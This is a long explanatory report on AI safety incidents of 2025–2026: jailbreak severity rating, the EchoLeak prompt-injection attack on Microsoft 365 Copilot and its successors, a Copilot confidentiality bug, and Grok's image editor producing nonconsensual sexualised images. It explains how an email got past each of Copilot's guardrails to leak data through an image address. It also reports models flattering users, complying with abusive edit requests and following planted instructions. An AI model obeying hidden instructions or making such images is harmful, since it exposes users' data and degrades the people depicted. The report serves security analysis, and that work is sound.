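Because jailbreaks vary so much, companies and researchers often disagree about whether one matters. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one. That month, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security group 0DIN worked on Fable 5. 0DIN had counted 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8, but 11 is a minimum because testing ended early when Fable 5 was suspended. A month later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. The two results are compatible, because a jailbreak can work without being universal and Anthropic had added a classifier between the two tests.

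Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers could find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new rates 0, whatever the model wrote. One that made a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have rated as serious in December 2021, on the draft's assumption that no other tool could find the flaw then. Today it would rate 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

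This is a sensible way to separate an embarrassing answer from a dangerous one, but a vendor that rates jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores. The draft limits this conflict of interest a little by letting reviewers raise the calculated rating but not lower it.

UK AISI expects safeguards to delay misuse without preventing it entirely. The cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so an ability that only a few well-safeguarded models have today will eventually be available in cheaper models with weaker safeguards. Until then, strong safeguards on the leading models give defenders time to prepare.

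## Microsoft 365 Copilot: hidden instructions and a failed confidentiality control

A prompt injection arrives in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, unlike a jailbreak, which comes from the user. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats and adds what it finds to the model's input. Because anyone can email the employee, that input can include text written by an attacker.

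In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email cause Copilot to leak an employee's data. Early in 2026, Microsoft fixed an ordinary coding error that had let Copilot summarise confidential emails despite a rule against it. In both cases, Copilot was using the permissions of an employee who was allowed to see the data, so the usual access checks did not stop it.

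### How one email could leak data

The model receives Microsoft's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved emails as a single sequence of tokens. Training can make it give some parts more weight than others, but nothing in the format forces it to treat an email purely as information. In an interview for Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), Aim cofounder Adir Gruss called this the basic design flaw and compared such a system to a person who does everything he reads.

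*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can block SQL injection by checking that the input has the expected structure, but prompt injections are written in ordinary language, which has no fixed structure to check.

In EchoLeak, the attacker's email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the message. The model then followed the email's instructions and put private data into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers request images automatically, so the request delivered the data. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link, although they do have to use Copilot. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but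 Reddy and Gujral describe it as retrieving the email in response to a question.

Microsoft had several guardrails against this kind of attack, and the email had to get past all of them. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), a report from those who discovered the vulnerability, explains why each one failed.

| Guardrail | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
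| Prompt injection classifier | Keep hidden instructions away from the model | The email read like a request to the employee |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | It did not recognise every way of writing a link |
| Browser restrictions | Load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service could contact other sites |
| Source references | Show which material an answer used | The email told the model not to mention it |

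Several layers are usually much safer than one, but the advantage is smaller against an attacker who can study them. If the classifier, the link filter and the browser restrictions each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. But the link filter follows fixed rules, so a link format that gets through once will get through every time until Microsoft changes the rules. An attacker can reuse a gap in the browser restrictions in the same way. Once an attacker knew both gaps, only the classifier could stop the attack, and one attempt in 10 would succeed. Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operated.

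### Dates, severity and harm

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, but more problems turned up in May. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft deployed the full fix on its servers that month, and Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on June 11. Gruss told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side" for such a repair, partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. If the May date is right, the repair took about four months.

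Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). The ratings differ because Microsoft judged that the attack crossed from one security domain into another and let an attacker alter some data, according to the public record reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The database's rating includes neither factor. Under the standard scoring formula, crossing domains would alone raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the ability to alter data accounts for the rest. Both ratings assume that an attacker needs no account and no action from the victim.

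No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that Microsoft's notice described the flaw as critical, closed and not exploited, and told customers they did not need to do anything. Aim knew of no affected customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. This evidence is fairly good but depends heavily on Microsoft, which runs the servers. Victims would have had trouble noticing an attack, because the answer did not name the email and the failed image looked like an ordinary display error.

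Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" here means researchers made it work against the live product, not that criminals used it. Their account relies largely on Aim's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the attack. In a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) describes the attack as an extended variant of ones researchers had already found in a dozen products.

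### Why filters leave some attacks through

Work emails are full of instructions, so a classifier that sees only the text may be unable to tell a prompt injection from a normal request. "Please send me the latest budget" could come from a manager writing to an employee or from a stranger who wants Copilot to act on it. A strict classifier would block a lot of ordinary mail. Ravia adds that good collections of real prompt injections are scarce, so developers have little data to train a classifier on, while attackers can vary the topic, tone and language as they like.

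A filter still makes attacks harder. Ravia's report gives no miss rate for Microsoft's classifier, and one successful attack isn't enough to estimate it. But even a low miss rate offers limited protection against someone who can send many emails. If a classifier misses 1% of hidden instructions and an attacker sends 500 independently worded emails, at least one will almost certainly get through. The classifier would also flag about 495 of them, which should warn the vendor, unless the attacker has tested the wording elsewhere first. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a defence do even better.

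Microsoft closed the attack path that Aim had reported, but researchers kept finding others. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which combined prompt injection with web security flaws. According to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), it could expose emails and authentication codes through a specially written web address. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) notes that the attack needed one click. In August, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Varonis described another chain of flaws, CoSnitch, which also planted text in Copilot's lasting memory. Microsoft patched both SearchLeak and CoSnitch.

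On December 3, 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a follow-up to EchoLeak. Each again began with an email that the victim did not have to open. Data could leak through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft fixed the three on September 17 and November 11 and 15, and Cato knew of no real-world attacks.

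Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made", as Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But more than a year after the EchoLeak fix, an email could still get past Microsoft's prompt injection defences and extract data through an image, which supports the researchers' conclusion.

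### Limiting what the assistant can reach or send

A vendor can also assume that some hidden instructions will reach the model and limit the damage they can do. Willison has a name, the "lethal trifecta", for the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model follows every instruction in the email. (It doesn't prevent other harm, such as a false summary.)

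Each removal makes Copilot less useful. It needs private data to answer questions about an employee's own work, and outside emails to summarise a customer's complaint. Blocking the ways data can get out limits Copilot less, because most answers don't need an image from an unknown website, but it also rules out some useful features, such as web search.

Microsoft lets organisations set some of these limits through data loss prevention (DLP) policies, which are rules about where sensitive information may go. A Microsoft notice to administrators lists policies that exclude outside emails, exclude files and emails with certain sensitivity labels, or stop Copilot from sending a prompt to web search. Copilot now alerts users when such a policy has restricted content, so they know an answer may be incomplete.

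Microsoft had suggested two of these limits as extra protection after EchoLeak. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* reports that organisations could block Copilot from using outside emails or use a planned feature to keep labelled emails away from it, though either might make Copilot less useful. Ravia said that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Gruss was more cautious and told Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration had left most organisations at risk. An outside email could not have started the attack if Copilot never retrieved such emails, so either Aim had overlooked that setting or it wasn't available in time.

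A more selective limit would depend on where each piece of text came from. Ravia argues that an email from outside an organisation should not be able to draw on data from inside it. Software could enforce this by letting Copilot use either outside emails or internal files for a given answer, but not both. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also prevent Copilot from comparing a supplier's emailed offer with the internal budget, which is the kind of task companies buy Copilot for.

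Reddy and Gujral propose a milder version, in which the software marks outside text and tells the model not to follow commands in it. This preserves more of Copilot's usefulness, but it still depends on the model following that instruction, so some attacks may get through.

Limits enforced by ordinary software don't depend on how persuasive an email is, but they can have gaps. EchoLeak got around the browser restrictions because the list of approved sites was too broad. AIAIAI.FYI notes that in ReLeak, a documented block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox (an isolated space for running code) failed. Even so, engineers can list and close every route out of a system, while they can't list every sentence that might mislead a model.

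### Confidential emails in Copilot's summaries

The fault of early 2026 affected one of these limits. A company can label an email "Confidential" and set a DLP policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. Tony Redmond tested this control for *Office 365 for IT Pros*, a long-running guide for administrators, after Microsoft had repaired his system. He sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Copilot said it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents.

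Before the repair, Copilot Chat did not apply the confidentiality rule to emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed a "code issue". No attacker was involved, and users did not have to word their questions in a special way.

Customers reported the fault on January 21, 2026, according to Office365ITPros. Microsoft issued its first alert 13 days later, on February 3, and began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. Microsoft wrote in the alert that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", which did not make clear that a confidentiality rule had failed. Few people noticed the alert until BleepingComputer covered the fault two weeks later.

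The fix then took more than two weeks to spread. Microsoft was still monitoring its progress on February 19, and TechInformed reports that the fix had reached most affected environments by February 20. Microsoft later told The Stack that it had deployed a "configuration update" worldwide for enterprise customers.

It is unclear whether this was a regression. Microsoft eventually gave January 21 as the start of the problem, but The Stack could not establish whether an update had broken the rule that day or customers had first noticed the problem then. Redmond asked Microsoft to publish a report on whether the fault had always existed or came from a change. Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations or emails were affected.

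Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, because Copilot returned only emails that the user had written. A fault limited to users' own emails is much less serious than a leak to an outsider. The fault also appeared on a support dashboard for England's National Health Service. The NHS told the BBC that the emails stayed with their authors and that no patient information had been exposed, according to TahawulTech. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether data had left any organisation.

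Microsoft's statement that its "data protection policies remained intact" is hard to accept, since the policy was meant to keep emails labelled confidential out of Copilot and did not do so. An employee might paste a summary into a document without realising that it drew on a confidential message. The fault also weakened a defence against prompt injection, because any hidden instructions that reached Copilot during those weeks could have caused it to retrieve the labelled emails.

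Redmond thought Microsoft should have caught the fault before release, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items and that folder is easy to check. A tester could put one labelled email in each folder and ask Copilot about it. The rule should give the same result every time, so a handful of messages would probably have revealed the fault. By contrast, testing a classifier for hidden instructions takes thousands of varied emails, and the classifier could still miss the next email an attacker writes.

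## Grok's image editing, December 2025 onwards: a safeguard repaired in stages

Copilot's confidentiality rule failed in two mail folders but worked elsewhere. Grok's image editor had similarly uneven protection in January 2026, because X repaired the safeguards mainly on the bot's public account and left other ways of using the editor open.

X introduced a tool for altering real photographs on December 29, 2025, according to Newswav. Without a jailbreak, a user could take a picture from someone else's post, ask Grok in a few ordinary words to change it, and get a sexualised image of the person. Grok then posted the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in their New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared edited pictures, including one of himself. Grok had already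 posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that, so image generation on X predates the editing tool.

Most of the people in the pictures had no part in the request. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. At least a quarter asked for an image. Of the replies that called on Grok, 97.5% were under another user's post. Some of the victims were children, and most were probably ordinary users and lesser-known influencers, since only 6% of the images in a separate collection showed public figures.

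### Rules that did not reach the new tool

X's rules on intimate media and illegal content apply only after an image exists. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that X's policy already allowed it to suspend accounts for sharing intimate media without consent. In early January, a spokesperson said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot.

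On January 14, Musk wrote that with the adult setting on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. This rule left a large gap, because an edit can humiliate someone without showing nudity.

A filter that checks only the text of the request would also miss many harmful edits. A request to change the clothes in a photograph is normal in a shopping app, but whether the edit is harmful depends on who is in the picture, how old they are and whether they agreed. The safeguard therefore has to check the photograph and the finished image too. Grok's filtering also failed in simpler cases that a text filter could have caught. Bouchaud found that Grok carried out requests that openly named extremist symbols.

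X does not seem to have assessed the danger beforehand. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

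According to Lieff Cabraser's *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation*, a lawsuit alleges that Grok's system prompt told the model to assume "good intent" when a request used words suggesting a young person. If that is true, xAI's instructions weakened Grok's refusals, as they had before its extremist replies in 2025. No court has ruled on the claim.

### How many images

Conger and colleagues counted more than 4.4 million Grok images from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Their data came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Two AI models classified a subset of the images, and people checked some of the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used a random sample instead. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reprints the CCDH's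 counts.

| Who | Images examined | Dates of those images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| New York Times | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 of 4.6 million | December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million |

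The CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample, or 0.5%, and estimated a total of about 23,000. For a share p in a random sample of n images, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 - p)/n)

This gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point for the 65%, or about 30,000 images either way. The range for images of children is proportionally much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle's statement that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse is therefore too firm. The CCDH also did not assess whether the sexualised images it counted were illegal.

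The CCDH's definition of "sexualised" affects its figure more than chance does. The definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* mentions that the CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish consent. Some of the three million images may show people who agreed, were dressed that way in the original, or don't exist. The Times's figure is lower partly because it counts only women and the newspaper chose a conservative estimate.

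All three studies cover only what Grok posted on X, not private images from its app and website. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children. The total number of harmful images could be higher or lower than the CCDH's estimate.

### What each repair left open

On January 8, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly. But anyone could still edit pictures in the separate app and on the website, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the next day.

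According to DW, the company set the limit to prevent abuse by anonymous users. A payment record makes users easier to trace but doesn't change what the tool will produce. Virginia later alleged that people continued to make abusive images after the change. Lawfare criticised Musk for charging for the feature instead of taking it offline until better guardrails were ready.

X announced two further measures on January 14, after pressure from European regulators. It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal, both through the Grok account and in the Grok chat inside X. Neither measure covered Grok's own app or website.

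The block by country also depended on laws that differ between places and change over time. In the UK, sharing an intimate image without consent was already illegal, but creating or requesting one became an offence only on February 6, according to Ofcom (2026), the online safety regulator. X did not name the countries where the block applied, so a user or regulator could not easily check whether it covered a particular one.

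The new limits also did not apply to images that Grok had already posted. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### Retesting the repairs

Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account now ignored most requests for the kind of edit X had banned, though it still made slightly less revealing edits. The news site MediaNama found that the account still complied in some cases and that the restrictions varied between paying users, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*.

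Reuters tested the Grok chatbot after X announced the new limits. Nine reporters in the US and the UK uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. The reporters had agreed to take part, but they told Grok that the people in the photos had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results.

| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
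|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so refusing them was clearly possible with current technology.

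The drop from 82% to 67% is weak evidence that Grok had improved. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten, and the two rounds may have used different prompts. Across both rounds, 24 prompts did not produce a sexualised image of the person, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others, it gave an error, did not answer or made a picture of someone else.

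Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that a reporter for The Verge tried three routes with photos of himself, and Grok complied on all three, free of charge. The table compares these routes with the public account.

| Route | What X announced on January 14 | What later tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Public Grok account | Block on revealing edits of real people | Mostly blocked, with inconsistent results |
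| Grok chat inside X | Block only in some countries | Still made intimate images of a man |
| Grok app | No new limit | Still made intimate images of a man |
| Grok website | No new limit | Still made intimate images of a man, without an account |

Someone who tested only the public account could have concluded that the January 14 repair had largely worked. To show that a repair works, a tester has to try to reproduce the original failure through every route to the feature. The result can also depend on the type of account, the country and the person in the photo. Four routes, three types of user (paying, free and logged out) and photos of either women or men make 24 combinations for each country, though some don't exist because a route may require an account.

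One refusal on each route is not enough either, since the answer can vary. If a tester makes n independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as

1 - 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 20 failed attempts, the limit is about 14%. It takes about 300 to bring it down to 1%.

A check on the image model itself, before it accepts a photo and after it finishes a picture, could protect every route that uses the model. The results suggest that X instead put its strictest check on the public account. Even with a shared check, testers would need to try each route, because one might run an older version or bypass the check.

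Problems persisted after January. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website, as well as public guides to getting around the restrictions. The images may have dated from before a repair, so they are clearer evidence of a failure to remove existing images than of a failure to block new ones. Virginia's investigators reported inconsistent results when they tested Grok shortly before the state sued in November.

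### The company's position

xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies". It has since put most of the responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as reported by Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave its fullest reply on November 23. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes its statement that sexual content involving minors and nonconsensual explicit images of real people have "no place on X or in Grok". The company said the people who tried to make such material had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said it had acted promptly and continued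 to adjust its protections as abusers changed tactics.

The company's account is a poor fit for the first weeks, when plain requests were enough. WIRED did find guides showing that some users looked for ways around the restrictions, but the Reuters reporters didn't circumvent anything. They told Grok outright that the person had not agreed, and it usually complied. The statement also refers to "explicit" images, so it is unclear whether the company forbids revealing but non-explicit edits on every route.

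### Regulators and courts

Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation on January 12. When X announced its new measures, Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but continued the investigation. Ofcom is investigating, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

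Like X's repairs, British law did not fully cover the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom concluded in February that it could not investigate standalone Grok for creating illegal images, but it was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. That month the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, began investigating X and xAI, including whether they had adequate safeguards against harmful images made from personal data.

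By October 14, Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It set aside X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without making a finding on them, after X fixed a separate fault in its age checks. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision against X, but promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

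The European Commission had asked X about Grok in September 2025, partly because of the antisemitic replies, according to IT-Online. On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, according to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). An official said X's repairs had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Commission had still not reached a decision on December 3, when Vergnolle urged it to rule that platforms can't leave built-in services out of their risk reports.

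An EU ban on AI tools for making nude images of people without their consent took effect that week. Vergnolle questions whether new rules will help if the Commission doesn't enforce the ones it has. The existing rules also have gaps. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the DSA sets no fixed deadline for removing sexual deepfakes, while new US and UK rules require platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

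California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, according to LexisNexis. Women whose likenesses appeared in Grok's images filed a proposed class action in a California federal court. In July a judge let them keep their names private because they reasonably feared retaliation, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling decided whether xAI was liable.

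On November 23, Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok and X under consumer protection laws. Both states allege that the companies misled people about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $25,000 in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia, but the total would depend on what the courts count as a violation. Both states also want court orders against further violations. The terms of any order would determine whether the companies have to fix the image editor everywhere or only on X.

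## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases cover ten incidents, because Grok posted extremist replies twice and Copilot had two unrelated faults. For jailbreaks, the tables use Anthropic's public test of February 2025.

| Incident | What changed | What failed | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Reward signals in training | The model's training against flattery | No |
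| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt, through an unauthorised edit | Review of prompt edits | No outside attacker |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that brought back old instructions | System prompt and the model's refusals | No, though trolls baited the bot |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New model, trained to follow instructions more closely | The model's refusals | No |
| Claude, August 2025 | Serving software | Serving software (no known guardrail failure) | No |
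| ChatGPT in long conversations | Only the length of the conversation | The model's safety training and output classifiers | No |
| Jailbreak test of Claude | Participants' prompts | Refusals and classifiers | Yes |
| Copilot, EchoLeak | Not disclosed | Injection classifier, link filter, browser restrictions | Yes |
| Copilot, confidential emails | Not disclosed | Product rule on labelled emails | No |
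| Grok's image editing | New feature | Image safeguards and product rules | An abusive user, but no jailbreak |

In the next table, "discovery" means the point by which the vendor clearly knew of the problem.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Change to discovery | Discovery to repair | Kind of repair | Checked by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | A few testers, vaguely, then users | 2 to 3 days | About 2 days | Prompt edit, then rollback | No known retest |
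| Grok, May 2025 | Users | Less than 2 days, including repair | Not disclosed separately | Edit reversed | Partly, through published prompts |
| Grok, July 2025 | Not disclosed | Less than 13 hours | At least 3 hours until shutdown | Bot switched off, old code removed | Partly, through published prompts |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google's own tests | Found during development | Released without repair | None, but later models scored better on text | No |
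| Claude, August 2025 | Users | About 3 weeks for the first fault | About 1 to 3 weeks, longer on Bedrock | Rollbacks and a routing fix | No |
| ChatGPT in long conversations | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | At least 5 weeks | New training, later safety summaries | Partly, with gaps found |
| Jailbreak test of Claude | Invited outsiders | 6 to 7 days of attempts | Not disclosed | New classifiers | Yes, with some jailbreaks found |
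| Copilot, EchoLeak | Outside researchers | Not disclosed | About 5 months, or 4 by another account | Fix on Microsoft's servers, after a first attempt in April fell short | Yes, with similar attacks found |
| Copilot, confidential emails | Customers | 13 days or more | More than 2 weeks | Code fix | Yes, on one system |
| Grok's image editing | Not disclosed | At most 7 days | First limit within days, gaps weeks later | Limits added in stages | Yes, with gaps found |

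Only half of the incidents were clearly regressions: GPT-4o, Grok in May and July, Gemini and Claude. The confidential emails incident may be a sixth, if an update broke the rule. Only EchoLeak and the jailbreak test required skill to get around a guardrail. In the others, ordinary use or a plain request was enough.

Vendors noticed the most visible failures fastest. Grok's replies were public, and GPT-4o was the default model for hundreds of millions of people. Claude's first fault initially affected less than 1% of requests to one model, and Anthropic took weeks to recognise it.

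Repairs were quickest when the vendor could restore an earlier version or switch the product off. Microsoft had no earlier, safe version of Copilot to restore after EchoLeak, so it had to develop a fix. Repairs could be slow even when the vendor responded quickly. Microsoft began deploying its fix for the confidential email problem within hours, but it took more than two weeks to reach most customers.

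### Did users notice before the vendor's tests?

Users or outside researchers found the problem before the vendor's formal tests did in five of the ten incidents: GPT-4o, Grok in May, Claude and both Copilot faults. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o before the launch, but the formal tests did not detect the problem. In three other incidents, the vendor has not disclosed who noticed the problem first.

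Gemini is the clear exception, since Google's own tests measured the rise in violations. The jailbreak test is a partial exception, since outsiders found the weakness but Anthropic had invited them to look for it.

Vendors expect to learn about some problems from users. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style and that its evaluations will sometimes lag behind. Relying on users is reasonable for tone, which millions of people notice at once, but it is a poor way to find a fault like Copilot's, because an employee reading a summary may not know that it drew on a confidential email.

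### Was the missing test for something nobody had listed?

This explanation fits few of the incidents. It best fits the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers, for which Anthropic added a test only afterwards. It partly fits GPT-4o. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, but its written principles already discouraged it.

In most of the other incidents, the vendor or the industry already knew the behaviour was a risk. Chatbots had produced hate speech long before Grok praised Hitler. OpenAI tested answers about suicide, Microsoft sold the rule meant to keep labelled emails out of Copilot, and X already had a policy on intimate images.

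The tests apparently did not reproduce the conditions in which the products failed. Grok failed in hateful threads while running the live bot's full instructions. ChatGPT's safeguards weakened after many messages, Copilot's rule failed in two mail folders, and Grok's image editor remained available through Grok's app and website after X had restricted the public account. xAI and Microsoft have not published what they tested beforehand, so they may have tested these conditions and missed the faults. Testing for familiar forbidden behaviours in more realistic situations would probably have prevented more failures than lengthening the list of forbidden behaviours.

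More tests would not have changed much for Gemini, because Google's existing ones had already found the problem.

### Did harmless changes do damage together?

The evidence for this is best in Claude's case. A routine load-balancing change made the earlier routing error much more common, and removing an old workaround exposed another bug.

OpenAI gave a similar but more tentative explanation for GPT-4o. In July, Grok's restored instructions probably did more damage because xAI had edited the prompt a few days earlier. EchoLeak also depended on a combination, but there the attacker put several gaps together. By contrast, a single edit to Grok's prompt was enough to cause the May failure, and a single new feature was enough for the image editor.

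A vendor can't test every combination of changes, because an update with ten adjustments contains 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. The vendor can test the one combination it plans to release, as OpenAI did with the merged GPT-4o, but this helps only if some test measures the behaviour that goes wrong. At Anthropic, by contrast, the routing error and the load-balancing change went live weeks apart. To test the two together, the engineers who made the second change would have had to know about a fault that nobody had yet found.

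### Accidents, accepted trade-offs and disputed intentions

Better testing helps most when a vendor doesn't know about a fault and would want to fix it. That describes Claude's faults, EchoLeak and, as far as anyone knows, the confidential emails. Faster reversal also helps, because some accidents will get past any test. Customers can do little about these faults themselves. Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon Web Services, told The Stack that most executives believe they have met their duty of care once they apply a confidentiality label. He said that in practice their security is no stronger than the provider's latest code push.

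The weakening of ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations also began as an accident. But once OpenAI knew about it, the company chose to keep offering long conversations before a repair was ready. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had learned of the weakness "over time", without giving a date, so outsiders can't tell how long it accepted the risk.

Google accepted a trade-off with Gemini 2.5 Flash, since it knew about the extra violations when it released the model. Anthropic also made a trade-off when it replaced its strictest prototype filters with ones that refused far fewer requests. GPT-4o belongs partly in this group because OpenAI did not intend the flattery but chose to launch despite its testers' doubts.

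Another test does little about a trade-off, because the vendor already has the result. Setting a limit before the results come in would help more. If Google had decided in advance that text violations could rise by at most, say, two percentage points, a rise of 8.7 points would have required an explicit exception, with reasons that someone outside the development team could examine. Publishing the violation rates would let customers judge whether they would have made the same choice.

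The three Grok incidents are harder to classify because people dispute what xAI intended. The company gave the time of the May edit almost to the minute, as Gizmodo noted, but did not name the person who made it. It had given a similar explanation in February. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that cofounder Igor Babuschkin attributed that unapproved edit to an employee who had come from OpenAI. Even if both explanations are true, two unapproved edits in three months mean that xAI had poor control over who could change the prompt.

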